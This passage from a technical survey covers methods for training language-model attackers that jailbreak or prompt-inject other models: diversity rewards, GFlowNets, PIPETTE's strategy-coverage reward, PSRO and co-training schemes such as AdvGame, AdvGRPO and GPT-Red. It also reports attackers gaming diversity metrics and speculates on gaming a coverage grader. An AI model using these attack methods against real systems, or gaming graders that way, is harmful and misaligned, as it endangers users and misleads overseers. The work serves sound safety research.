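The bonus lowered the success rate by about ten points, while OPEFO had little effect. In the samples the researchers read, attackers trained with OPEFO or with no entropy control nearly always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. The bonus added only other fictional or professional framings, such as documentaries, training courses and consultancy work.

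Even a perfectly tuned bonus would favor kinds of attack that can be worded in more ways. Suppose the bonus has weight $b$ and measures the entropy of the whole text. The best policy then gives each text a probability proportional to $e^{R/b}$, so a kind of attack with $n_k$ equally good wordings gets a share proportional to $n_k e^{R_k/b}$. If two kinds work equally well but one has 10,000 wordings and the other has 100, the first gets 99% of the attempts. The adaptive rule also removes most of the bonus once attacks succeed, and the attackers in Tava's experiments produced less varied attacks as their success rates rose.

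### New wording and new meaning

Hong and colleagues introduced *curiosity-driven red teaming* in 2024. Besides an entropy bonus, their attacker earns novelty rewards for differing from its own past prompts, both in wording and in embedding. In outline, an output $y$ earns

$$R(y)-\lambda_1\,\text{SelfBLEU}(y)-\lambda_2\,\overline{\cos}(y),$$

where the last two terms measure how closely $y$ resembles the earlier prompts, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their weights.

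This gives repeated attacks diminishing returns, which plain expected reward does not. Suppose the similarity measure recognises kinds of attack perfectly, so that attack $k$ earns $R_k-\lambda h_k$, where $h_k$ is its share of all past attempts. With $\lambda=0.2$, the toy attacker's two better attacks earn the same once the first makes up 75% of the history and the second 25%. With $\lambda$ below 0.1, the first attack always earns more, and with $\lambda=2$, 5% of the attacker's attempts use the attack worth 0.1. These shares cover the whole history, so the last checkpoint can still produce a narrow range of attacks.

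Novelty rewards of this kind did badly in two later comparisons. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, added them to PPO and sampled 10,000 prompts against each of several chatbots. Against two safety-trained models, Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat, no prompt drew a reply with a toxicity score above 0.2. When Kwon and colleagues added them to PPO, the success rate fell from 92% to 37% and the number of distinct successful attacks rose only from 3 to 4. The likely reason is that failed attacks can also be novel, so when nearly every attack fails, most of the reward comes from novelty. However, both groups were testing novelty rewards as a rival to their own method, and more tuning might have improved the results.

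*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gets some of its variety from outside the attacker. A language model first writes many different goals or extracts them from a dataset of past attacks. Each goal has its own yes-or-no question about the defender's response, and the reward is the probability that a judge model assigns to "yes". The attacker sees the goal in its prompt and gets little reward for achieving a different one, so it cannot score well by making the same request every time. Another reward, for staying close to an example attack for that goal, discourages collapse.

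This ensures variety in the attacks' goals but not in their methods. Beutel and colleagues noticed that their attacker often relied on a few tactics, so they had it write several attacks in a row on each goal with its earlier attempts in view. They rewarded it for attacks that both succeeded and differed from those attempts. Their measure of difference focuses on style and tactics.

An attacker can satisfy diversity measures that compare whole texts without changing its strategy. RL-Hammer, a 2025 method that trains prompt-injection attackers with GRPO, offers diversity rewards based on overlap in wording or on embedding distance. According to *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), RL-Hammer's developers reported that the attacker satisfied these rewards by changing letter case and wording or by putting irrelevant text in front, while reusing the same strategy. For example, two identical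 60-word attacks share all their three-word sequences. Adding a different 60-word preamble to each leaves the attacks unchanged but cuts the measured overlap to about a third, because the full texts share only 58 of 178 distinct sequences.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, give up the aim of maximising reward. Instead, the attacker learns to write each text with a probability proportional to its reward, so a good attack keeps its share even if another is slightly better. Lee and colleagues define the reward as

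$$\tilde R(y)=\exp\Big(\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log c(y,z)\big]\Big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/\gamma}.$$

Here $c(y,z)$ is a classifier's probability that the defender's reply $z$ to the prompt $y$ is toxic. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ keeps the text natural, and the temperatures $\tau$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly each factor is weighted. This target has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, so the main novelty is how the attacker learns it.

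Training minimises the *trajectory balance* loss,

$$\big(\log Z+\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\tilde R(y)\big)^2,$$

where $Z$ is a learned estimate of the sum of $\tilde R$ over all possible texts. The loss is zero for every text only if $\pi_\theta(y)=\tilde R(y)/Z$. It also applies to texts that the current policy did not write. Lee and colleagues use this by training on samples drawn at other temperatures and on stored prompts from earlier in training, which lets the attacker relearn an attack it has almost abandoned.

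The temperature $\tau$ is hard to choose. Suppose one prompt in a thousand has a toxicity score of 1 and all the others score 0.1. At $\tau=1$, the attacker samples prompts in proportion to their scores and picks the best one only 1% of the time, because the others are so numerous. At $\tau=0.1$, it picks the best prompt almost every time, but a second prompt that scored 0.9 would be only 35% as likely as the best one, and at $\tau=0.01$ it would almost never appear. When Lee and colleagues varied $\tau$ between 0.01 and 1, they got prompts that were diverse or effective, but not both.

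They therefore added a second stage. They kept every prompt from GFlowNet training that passed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then returned to the original model and trained it on these prompts by maximum likelihood, giving each equal weight. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the second stage took about two hours, compared with 42 for the first.

Against Gemma-2b-it, a policy gradient attacker trained with REINFORCE succeeded 98% of the time by repeating nearly the same prompt. The GFlowNet succeeded 12% of the time alone and 85% with the second stage. Lee and colleagues also tested the same prompts on ten other models. The REINFORCE attacker's prompts worked 91% of the time on one of them and never on the other nine, while the two-stage attacker's success rates ranged from 23% to 77%.

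They also trained a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it to refuse each method's prompts. The two-stage attacker succeeded 81% to 92% of the time against copies trained on the other methods' prompts, but less than 4% of the time against the copy trained on its own prompts. That copy had an advantage against the two-stage attacker because its training prompts came from the same source, but it also resisted the other methods' attacks.

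GFlowNet training can itself be unstable, largely because of $Z$. Gradient descent on the trajectory balance loss moves the parameters along

$$2\big(\log\tilde R(y)-\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log Z\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

This is a score-function update with $\log\tilde R-\log\pi_\theta$ as the reward and $\log Z$ as the baseline. The term $-\log\pi_\theta$ lowers an attack's reward the more often the policy uses it, but the comparison with the baseline works only if $Z$ is about right. For the toy attacker, whose rewards add up to 2, suppose the policy uses the attack worth 0.9 in 90% of its attempts. With the correct $Z$, the bracket is $-0.69$ and training makes that attack rarer. If the estimate of $Z$ is 0.5, the bracket is $+0.69$ and training makes the overused attack even more common. This error only adds noise on the policy's own samples, where it averages out like that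 of any constant baseline, but it does not average out on stored attacks.

Kwon and colleagues remove $Z$ in Stable-GFlowNet by comparing attacks in pairs:

$$\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}-\log\frac{\tilde R(y_1)}{\tilde R(y_2)}\Big]^2.$$

The best policy is the same as before, but each attack in a pair now acts as a baseline for the other. Two further changes deal with unreliable rewards. Training ignores pairs with similar rewards, because randomness in the defender's replies could explain the difference. A filter replaces the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/\gamma}$ and gives no reward to a text whose least likely tokens are too improbable.

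Ignoring close pairs could let the variety of attacks narrow somewhat. The logarithms of the toy attacker's two best rewards differ by 0.105. If the attacker wrote only those two attacks and the threshold were 0.2, training would ignore every pair and so would not correct an uneven split between them. Kwon and colleagues rely on stored attacks for other comparisons.

They sampled 1,024 attacks from each trained attacker against a small Qwen model and grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity:

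| Method | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 92% | 3 |
| GFlowNet with trajectory balance | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The pairwise loss accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate set of runs, trajectory balance with the reference-model factor found 14 distinct attacks. Replacing that factor with the filter, which changes the reward, gave the largest single gain and raised the number to 67. Removing $Z$ raised it to 108, and ignoring close pairs raised it to 121.

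The counts of distinct attacks may also overstate variety. In both GFlowNet studies the attacker chose its own subject, and embeddings are sensitive to subject, so an attacker that used one trick on a hundred subjects could look highly varied. Testing attacks on retrained defenders avoids this problem. After Kwon and colleagues trained a defender on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still worked, but only 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks worked against a defender trained on Stable-GFlowNet's.

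### Keeping an archive

*Quality-diversity search* avoids the policy gradient altogether. Rainbow Teaming, an example from 2024, keeps a grid in which each cell stands for a combination of topic and style. A frozen language model rewrites stored attacks to fit different cells, and a new attack replaces the one in its cell if it works better. Because attacks are compared only within a cell, no single attack can take over the grid. But the variety is limited to topics and styles the developers chose in advance, and the results depend on how well the frozen model follows instructions. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, 66% of Rainbow Teaming's attacks succeeded and 33 were distinct. After a defender was trained on these attacks, 83% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded against it.

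### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE (He and colleagues, November 2026) grew out of a comparison between RL-Hammer and PISmith as sources of training data for defenders. The researchers ran both against Qwen3-4B, a small open model acting as an agent, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an injected task. PISmith hijacked the agent at least once on 68.75% of the pairs, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the agent separately against each collection of successful attacks, and tested the two resulting agents on 40 hard cases with three unseen kinds of attack. Although PISmith was the more successful attacker, training on its attacks produced the weaker defender. The strongest of the three unseen attacks hijacked that agent in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

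With 40 cases, the difference is 19 to 11, about twice the standard error if we treat the two sets of results as independent. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and with supervised training. In those three comparisons the gap was only one or two cases, and one of them favoured PISmith. The result is a good reason to doubt that success rates predict how useful attacks are as training data, but it does not show that they are usually misleading.

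He and colleagues suspected that PISmith was applying a few strategies to more and more tasks. A strategy here is a way of overriding the user's instruction, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete. Their remedy rewards the attacker for successes that its earlier strategies cannot explain:

1. When an attack succeeds, a language model describes each way in which it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
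2. An encoder turns the descriptions into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $X$. Sparse dictionary learning then finds 32 reusable components, the columns of $D$, by minimising
$$\tfrac12\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_{1,1}.$$
The first term makes combinations of components reproduce the descriptions, and the second makes each combination use only a few of them.
3. For a new attack, the method finds the components that best reconstruct its descriptions. A second language model, the grader, sees the top five and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over the attack's descriptions, the rating becomes the *explainability score*, ES.
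4. The attacker earns a coverage reward of
$$r_{\text{cov}}=r_{\text{success}}\,(1-\text{ES}),$$
in addition to the usual reward for success.
5. Every 25 updates, the method rebuilds the dictionary from the descriptions it already holds and from new ones with a score below 0.5.

Because novelty is multiplied by success, a novel attack that fails earns nothing, which removes one weakness of the earlier novelty rewards. The method also keeps old descriptions, so the attacker gains little by returning to a strategy it dropped a hundred updates ago. These descriptions leave out names, account numbers and other details, so rewording an attack should not make it look new.

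PIPETTE samples six attacks at a time for each pair of tasks and normalises each kind of reward separately. If all six succeed, the success reward gives GRPO no signal, and the coverage reward can decide the direction of the update. But normalisation discards the scale of the rewards, so one attack graded 4 among five graded 5 gets a coverage advantage of the same size as if it had been graded 1. A single grading error can therefore have a large effect.

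He and colleagues tested whether the attackers kept discovering strategies by building a series of dictionaries, each from all the successful attacks an attacker had produced so far. They measured how well each dictionary explained ChatInject, a published set of attacks that imitate the formatting of chat messages. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's later reached about 0.60. Against the Llama model, the scores were 0.35 and 0.77. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted downwards after the first two dictionaries. PISmith cannot have lost strategies, because each collection of successful attacks only grows. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may have come to dominate the dictionary. If so, the score depends partly on how often a strategy appears.

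The defenders trained on PIPETTE's attacks were the hardest to hijack. The table gives the success rate of the strongest of the three unseen attacks on the 40 cases:

| Defender and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
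| Llama 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Variety did not reduce attack success here. PIPETTE's attacker hijacked the agent at least once on 70.54% of the training pairs with Qwen3-4B and 41.07% with Llama, more than either rival.

The defender's training method mattered at least as much as the attacks. Supervised training gave lower hijacking rates than reinforcement learning in every comparison, but it made the agents less useful. The Llama agent completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and between 15% and 30% after supervised training, and an agent that gives up on a task is hard to hijack. PIPETTE's training method for defenders avoids this loss. It teaches the agent to check its inputs for injected instructions and rewards individual tokens as well as whole outcomes. With that method, the Llama agent completed 41% of ordinary tasks, and two search attacks with about 250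 attempts per case hijacked it in 0% and 2.5% of the 40 cases. Because these last results combine better attacks with better training, the effect of variety can't be separated out.

He and colleagues did not run PIPETTE's attacker without the coverage reward, so it is also uncertain how much of the improvement in the table comes from that reward. Their attacker was trained on a wider range of tasks too, with 12 pairs of tasks per update compared with four for RL-Hammer and PISmith. They acknowledge that the attackers differed in sampling and in the size of their collections, and that low coverage may not be the only cause of weak defenders. They have not checked the grader's ratings against human judgement.

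An attacker might still exploit the coverage reward, because the method checks whether the whole attack succeeded but not which part was responsible. An attacker could add a harmless passage that looks like a new strategy to an attack that already works. If the grader scored the old strategy 1 and the new passage 0, the average would be 0.5 and the attack would earn half the maximum coverage reward. Removing the passage and trying the attack again would expose this, but would take more queries.

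### What variety costs and when to pay for it

The biggest drawback of rewarding variety may be failed training runs. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen attacker to pursue any goal described in words. Each prompt named a goal, gave a specific example of it and suggested a way to disguise the request. Without a diversity term, the best attacker's success rate on the training goals was 85%, compared with 34% for the untrained model, but its successful attacks were slightly less varied.

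Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks with low average similarity to a fixed set of attacks by the untrained model. In one set-up, success on the training goals fell slightly, but success on new goals rose, and the successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. In another set-up, with a different defender and judge and three passes through the data instead of one, training collapsed and hardly any attacks worked. They could not explain the collapse. They gave the two rewards equal weight in both set-ups, lacked the computing budget to try other weights, and ran each set-up only once.

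One possible cause is that they added the diversity reward to the success reward, so a failed attack could still earn a reward for looking unusual. PIPETTE multiplies the two instead. The fixed reference set also does little to keep attacks varied, because an attacker that finds one attack far from the set can repeat it without losing any diversity reward.

Whether variety is worth these drawbacks depends on what the attacks are for. One strong attack is enough to show that a defender is unsafe, and a diversity term may only slow the search for it. But if a narrow attacker fails, that is weak evidence that the defender can resist attacks the attacker never tried.

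Variety is more useful when the attacks will be used as training data or to test other models. For these purposes, a lower success rate per attempt often matters little. The entropy bonus that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested lowered success from 84% to 73%, which raises the chance that two independent attempts both fail from about 3% to 7%. The risk of collapse matters more than this drop, so a developer who adds a diversity term should plan to repeat runs and read samples of the attacks.

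A developer who can retrain the attacker after every repair to the defender needs less variety within a single run, because each repair removes the reward for whichever attack currently dominates. PIPETTE trains the attacker only once, against the original agent, so it cannot find weaknesses that appear only after the agent has learned to resist the first set of attacks.

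## Training against several or changing opponents

Diversity rewards change how an attack is scored. A developer can instead leave the scoring alone and change the defender so that no single attack stays best. The attacker might train against earlier versions of the defender, several defenders at once, or one defender that learns to refuse each batch of attacks before the next round begins.

### Responding to the latest opponent or to all of them

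Rock-paper-scissors shows why the choice of opponent matters. Suppose both players start with rock, and each repeatedly trains a best response to the other's latest strategy. Both switch to paper, then scissors, then rock, and repeat this cycle forever. At every point, an opponent who knows the current strategy can always beat it.

Averaging over this cycle is not a reliable fix. In the ordinary game, the players use each move a third of the time, which happens to be the equilibrium. But if rock's win over scissors counts double, the equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. The players still cycle evenly through the three moves, so an opponent who always plays rock gains a third of a point per round against their average.

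In *fictitious play*, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Suppose both players start with rock under ordinary scoring, and keep their current move when another is equally good. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on:

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain of a best response to the average | Length of the latest run |
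|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 26% | 33% | 41% | 0.083 | 24 |
| 976 | 33% | 36% | 31% | 0.027 | 75 |
| 9,964 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.008 | 243 |

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average of each player's past moves in fictitious play approaches equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. But each player's current move keeps cycling, in longer and longer runs. Fictitious play therefore gives each learner a steadier opponent to train against, although the latest policy is still fully exploitable.

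Convergence can also be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that exploitability under fictitious play always shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt t$, as it does in the table. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved this, even for games where ties have no effect. For every whole number $k\ge2$, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a game in which exploitability shrinks only as $t^{-1/k}$. The game for $k=4$ has 20 actions per player, and cutting exploitability tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

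*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) apply the same idea to neural networks. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, start with one policy per player and repeat three steps:

1. Play many games between every pair of opposing policies and record the average scores in a table.
2. Treat the stored policies as the moves of a small game, and use the table to decide how often each player should use each policy.
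3. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning, against opponents drawn with those frequencies, and add it to the collection.

If the second step puts all the weight on the newest policy, PSRO reduces to training against only the latest opponent. If it weights all policies equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play. With equilibrium weights, PSRO solves rock-paper-scissors quickly. Starting from rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium of the game with only rock and paper is to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. The table then includes all three moves, and its equilibrium is to play each a third of the time.

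Lanctot and colleagues point out that PSRO has to find every move in this game because the equilibrium uses all of them. If each stored attacker could use only one kind of attack, an equilibrium with a hundred kinds would take at least a hundred training runs. A language model can mix several kinds in one policy, which could reduce that number, but only if training doesn't narrow the mix. Equilibrium weights may also leave out some stored opponents entirely, so the new policy never learns to face them. To prevent this, Lanctot and colleagues give every stored policy at least a small probability.

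Filling in the table of scores takes a lot of computation too. With 10 attackers and 10 defenders it has 100 entries, and adding one of each requires 21 more. Estimating a success rate to within a standard error of 1.6 percentage points can take 1,000 attempts, so those 21 entries could require 21,000 conversations. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulated games as PSRO's main use of computing time. Training is also slow because each new policy may have to relearn basic skills. Lanctot and colleagues also built a faster version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel, each against slightly outdated copies of the others.

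### One adversary or several in robust control

Work on robust control has directly compared one learned adversary with several. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained a controller and a single adversary in turn, holding one fixed while the other learned. The adversary pushed on chosen points of a simulated robot, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper, and received the negative of the controller's reward. They trained 50 controllers per task from different random seeds. On four walking and swimming tasks, the controllers trained with an adversary earned more reward on average than those trained without one, even in tests with no disturbance.

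Pinto and colleagues let the adversary learn because a controller can overfit to a fixed one. They warned that very strong forces make training unstable, and that an adversary with enough force can keep the controller from ever succeeding. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), an adversary can also learn faster than the controller, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Two-speed learning also requires a fast adversary, but only while the controller takes tiny steps. *Taming the Adversary* instead divides the controller's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance, so a larger disturbance helps the adversary only if it raises the cost enough to make up for its size.

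Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, tested whether controllers trained against one adversary could withstand others. They paired each controller with adversaries from training runs that used different seeds. Controllers that had earned high rewards against their own adversary did very badly against the others, so the reward at the end of training was a poor measure of how exploitable a controller was.

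They then trained controllers against three or five adversaries, with different random starting weights, and drew one at random for each episode. Only the chosen adversary learned from that episode. Controllers trained with three adversaries generally held up when the researchers swapped in adversaries from other runs. The table shows average rewards over ten seeds in tests where the researchers raised the friction of some body parts and lowered that of others:

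| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random friction and mass, no adversary | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries helped the hopper a lot, the cheetah moderately and the ant hardly at all. Random variation in friction and mass, which needs no learned adversary, worked better on two of the three robots. On the hopper, results improved as the population grew to three adversaries, then began to decline. The total number of simulated steps was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population had less data to learn from, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not establish that this caused the decline.

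They do not know why populations help. One possible reason is that a single adversary of the usual kind cannot represent the right mixture. Suppose a robot must handle a strong, steady wind from either the north or the south. If the adversary draws its force from a Gaussian at every step, it can blow steadily from one side, and the robot learns to lean that way. It can also blow at random around zero, but then the gusts roughly cancel. It cannot pick a side at the start of each episode and keep to it. Two adversaries can cover both cases, with one blowing from each side.

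This reason would not apply to language models, which can choose a kind of attack in their first few words and then carry it out. A population of language-model attackers could still help if training narrows each one to a different attack. But if one attack works best whatever the starting weights, they may all end up using it.

### Hard environments that someone can solve

An adversary that designs whole environments can win too easily. If a maze generator earns a reward whenever a navigator fails, its best maze has no path to the goal, and the navigator learns nothing from it. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with PAIRED, which trains two navigators and rewards the generator for *regret*, the difference between their scores:

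$$\text{regret}=\text{score of the second navigator}-\text{score of the first}.$$

Regret is zero for an impossible maze, because both navigators fail, and for an easy one, because both succeed. If the second navigator solves a maze 80% of the time and the first solves it 20% of the time, the generator's reward is 0.6. The second navigator, like the generator, is trained to widen this gap, while the first is trained to close it. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) also aims to train robust agents when the adversary can choose unrealistically hard conditions.

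PAIRED has a sound theory but was hard to train. The generator places walls one at a time and gets its reward only after both navigators have tried the finished maze, so its gradient is noisy. Its policy can also lose entropy early and keep producing similar mazes. The estimate of regret depends on the navigators' skill, since the generator gets no reward for a solvable maze if neither navigator has learned to solve it. In 2023 Mediratta and colleagues gave the generator a stronger entropy bonus and trained one navigator partly to imitate the other, to stop it falling too far behind. With changes like these, PAIRED matched or beat methods that select and edit randomly generated environments, on mazes and a car-racing task.

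Regret could be useful for language-model attackers too. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases in which a reasonable reply to the user breaks a rule in the automatic checker. An attacker rewarded only when one defender fails and another succeeds would gain nothing from a case that no defender could pass. This method requires a second defender good enough to show that success is possible.

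### Repairs that leave related attacks open

In all these methods the defender improves against the opponents it has met, but two studies of the board game Go show that this improvement may not carry over to new ones. In 2023 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though amateurs could beat the attacker. Its most reliable method was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring without KataGo detecting the threat.

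In 2024 Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions of this type, repeated rounds of training against newly trained attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the same encircling pattern, so the defenders had learned to stop particular versions of it but not the pattern in general.

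The attackers in both studies learned with the help of tree search, so the results provide little evidence about noisy policy gradients. They do show that a defender's record against every opponent in its training history can be a poor measure of how exploitable it is. To measure exploitability, a developer has to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it.

### Retraining the defender between rounds

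In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) make an attacker explore by repeatedly fine-tuning the defender. They train the attacker with a GFlowNet objective, collect the prompts that draw harmful replies, and fine-tune the defender to refuse them. They then reset the attacker to its original weights, clear its store of past attempts, and repeat the process against the fine-tuned defender.

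If the toy attacker from earlier sections learned this way, it would settle on the attack worth 1.0 in the first round. Once the defender refused that attack, the one worth 0.9 would be the best in the second round. Each round could end with a narrow attacker, but the attacks pooled across the rounds would be varied. Resetting the attacker restores the variety of the original model, which matters because a narrow attacker can get stuck on a blocked attack.

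The final defender learns from the attacks of all rounds, so it is less likely to forget how to refuse the early ones. In the main experiments, the variety of attacks stopped increasing after about five rounds. Training the attacker against a small Qwen model took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and the repairs added 1 hour and 18 minutes, about 6%. Repairs to a large commercial model could take much longer.

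Yun and colleagues tested the method by training one defender on prompts from *Active Attacks* and another on prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet, with the same number of reward queries for both attackers. The *Active Attacks* prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against the GFlowNet-trained defender, while the GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the defender trained on *Active Attacks*. The paper describes this as a gain of more than 400-fold, but the two rates come from different attackers facing different defenders, so their ratio does not measure how much an attacker improved. The result still suggests that the *Active Attacks* prompts covered most of what the GFlowNet prompts did and much more.

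Yun and colleagues also sorted prompts into categories of harm, such as privacy or hate, and found that their attacks were more varied across these categories than those of the other methods. The categories describe the subject of a request, so this measure cannot show whether the attacker found more ways of getting round a refusal.

### Two language models that learn together

AdvGame (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*) removes the separate rounds and updates both models at every step. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and has to reword it without changing its meaning. The attacker is rewarded when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Paulus and colleagues avoided a strictly zero-sum reward because it would let the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish.

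A judge model compares two attacks and picks the better one. If $x_w$ is the winner and $x_l$ the loser, the attacker $\pi$ minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w)\,\pi(x_l)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. This is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). It makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, compared with the reference model. Unlike GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of identical scores, it usually gets a signal even when both attacks fail, because the judge still has to pick one. Two attacks that fail equally badly may produce a more or less arbitrary choice, though.

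Training with GRPO showed what Paulus and colleagues call "pronounced instability". The defender's reward behaved erratically and declined over time. The table gives attack success rates on three public collections of jailbreak prompts, for defenders based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a judge that scores each reply | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
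| DPO with a judge that compares pairs | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| DPO, attacker trained only to follow the format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| DPO with a judge that scores each reply | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| DPO without averaged models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The comparison between GRPO and DPO also changes the judge. When DPO used a judge that scored each reply separately, it did about as poorly as GRPO, so much of the gap may come from the judge. Paulus and colleagues suspect that models find this kind of judge easier to exploit. They also say that better tuning and reward design might improve GRPO.

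The last row concerns the models that write the training samples. In the standard set-up, their parameters are a running average over recent checkpoints. Removing the average hurt DPO more than any other change did. Averaging parameters does not generally average behaviour, but successive checkpoints are similar enough that the running average probably acts as a steadier opponent, somewhat like the average in fictitious play.

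Whether two such models should cycle depends on what the defender can know about the attack when it responds. Paulus and colleagues show that their game, with its KL penalties, has a single equilibrium if each player can choose a separate response to every input. The defender's best reply to a prompt then does not depend on how often the attacker sends it, so learning to stop one attack never reopens another. In matching pennies, the players cycle because the defender can guard against only one attack at a time.

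However, in this argument the ideal defender sees the original request and its label, harmful or harmless, but a real defender sees only the reworded prompt. If the attacker can turn a harmful and a harmless request into nearly the same text, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses each kind of request, and the players could start cycling again. A neural network also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so fixing its reply to one attack can weaken its reply to another.

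### Making GRPO work in co-training

GRPO did work for Bullwinkel and colleagues, who call their method AdvGRPO. They trained the attacker alone before co-training began, switched between attacker and defender every 10 steps, and normalised each kind of reward separately before adding them. Separate normalisation gives the rewards equal influence even when they vary by different amounts. Without it, if attack success scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 within a group and coherence scores have one of 0.04, the sum mostly reflects attack success.

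To find out which parts mattered, they removed one at a time and ran each version with three seeds for 300 steps. The table gives attack success rates against the trained defender, as the mean and standard deviation across seeds:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 1.9 ± 0.6% |
| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% | 2.1 ± 1.4% |
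| Players alternate every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 1.9 ± 0.5% |
| No pretrained attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% | 3.1 ± 2.2% |

All 12 runs were stable by the paper's measure, which was the defender's helpfulness. But on WildJailbreak, the spread between seeds was about three times as wide without separate normalisation or without the pretrained attacker. A developer who trained only once with either version could get a fairly robust defender or a weak one, and could not tell which from the helpfulness curve.

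Three seeds are too few to be sure of this. If the true spreads were equal and the results normally distributed, a ratio this large would appear about one time in ten. The differences in average success on WildJailbreak are no larger than about one standard error.

The explanation for pretraining the attacker is plausible, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that without pretraining, the defender dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Most groups then provide little training signal for either player. Training with a larger attacker also produced a stronger defender. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time against a defender co-trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker and 21.2% of the time against one co-trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker.

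The figures are not enough to determine whether AdvGRPO or AdvGame produces the more robust defender, because the two teams started from the same Qwen model but scored it differently. Before any training, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a success rate of 85.9% for WildJailbreak prompts against that model, while Paulus and colleagues measured 69.6%.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI published the largest example of co-training in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker called GPT-Red with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. Most of GPT-Red's attacks are prompt injections, and it can edit only a limited part of what the targeted agent reads, such as one search result or one file.

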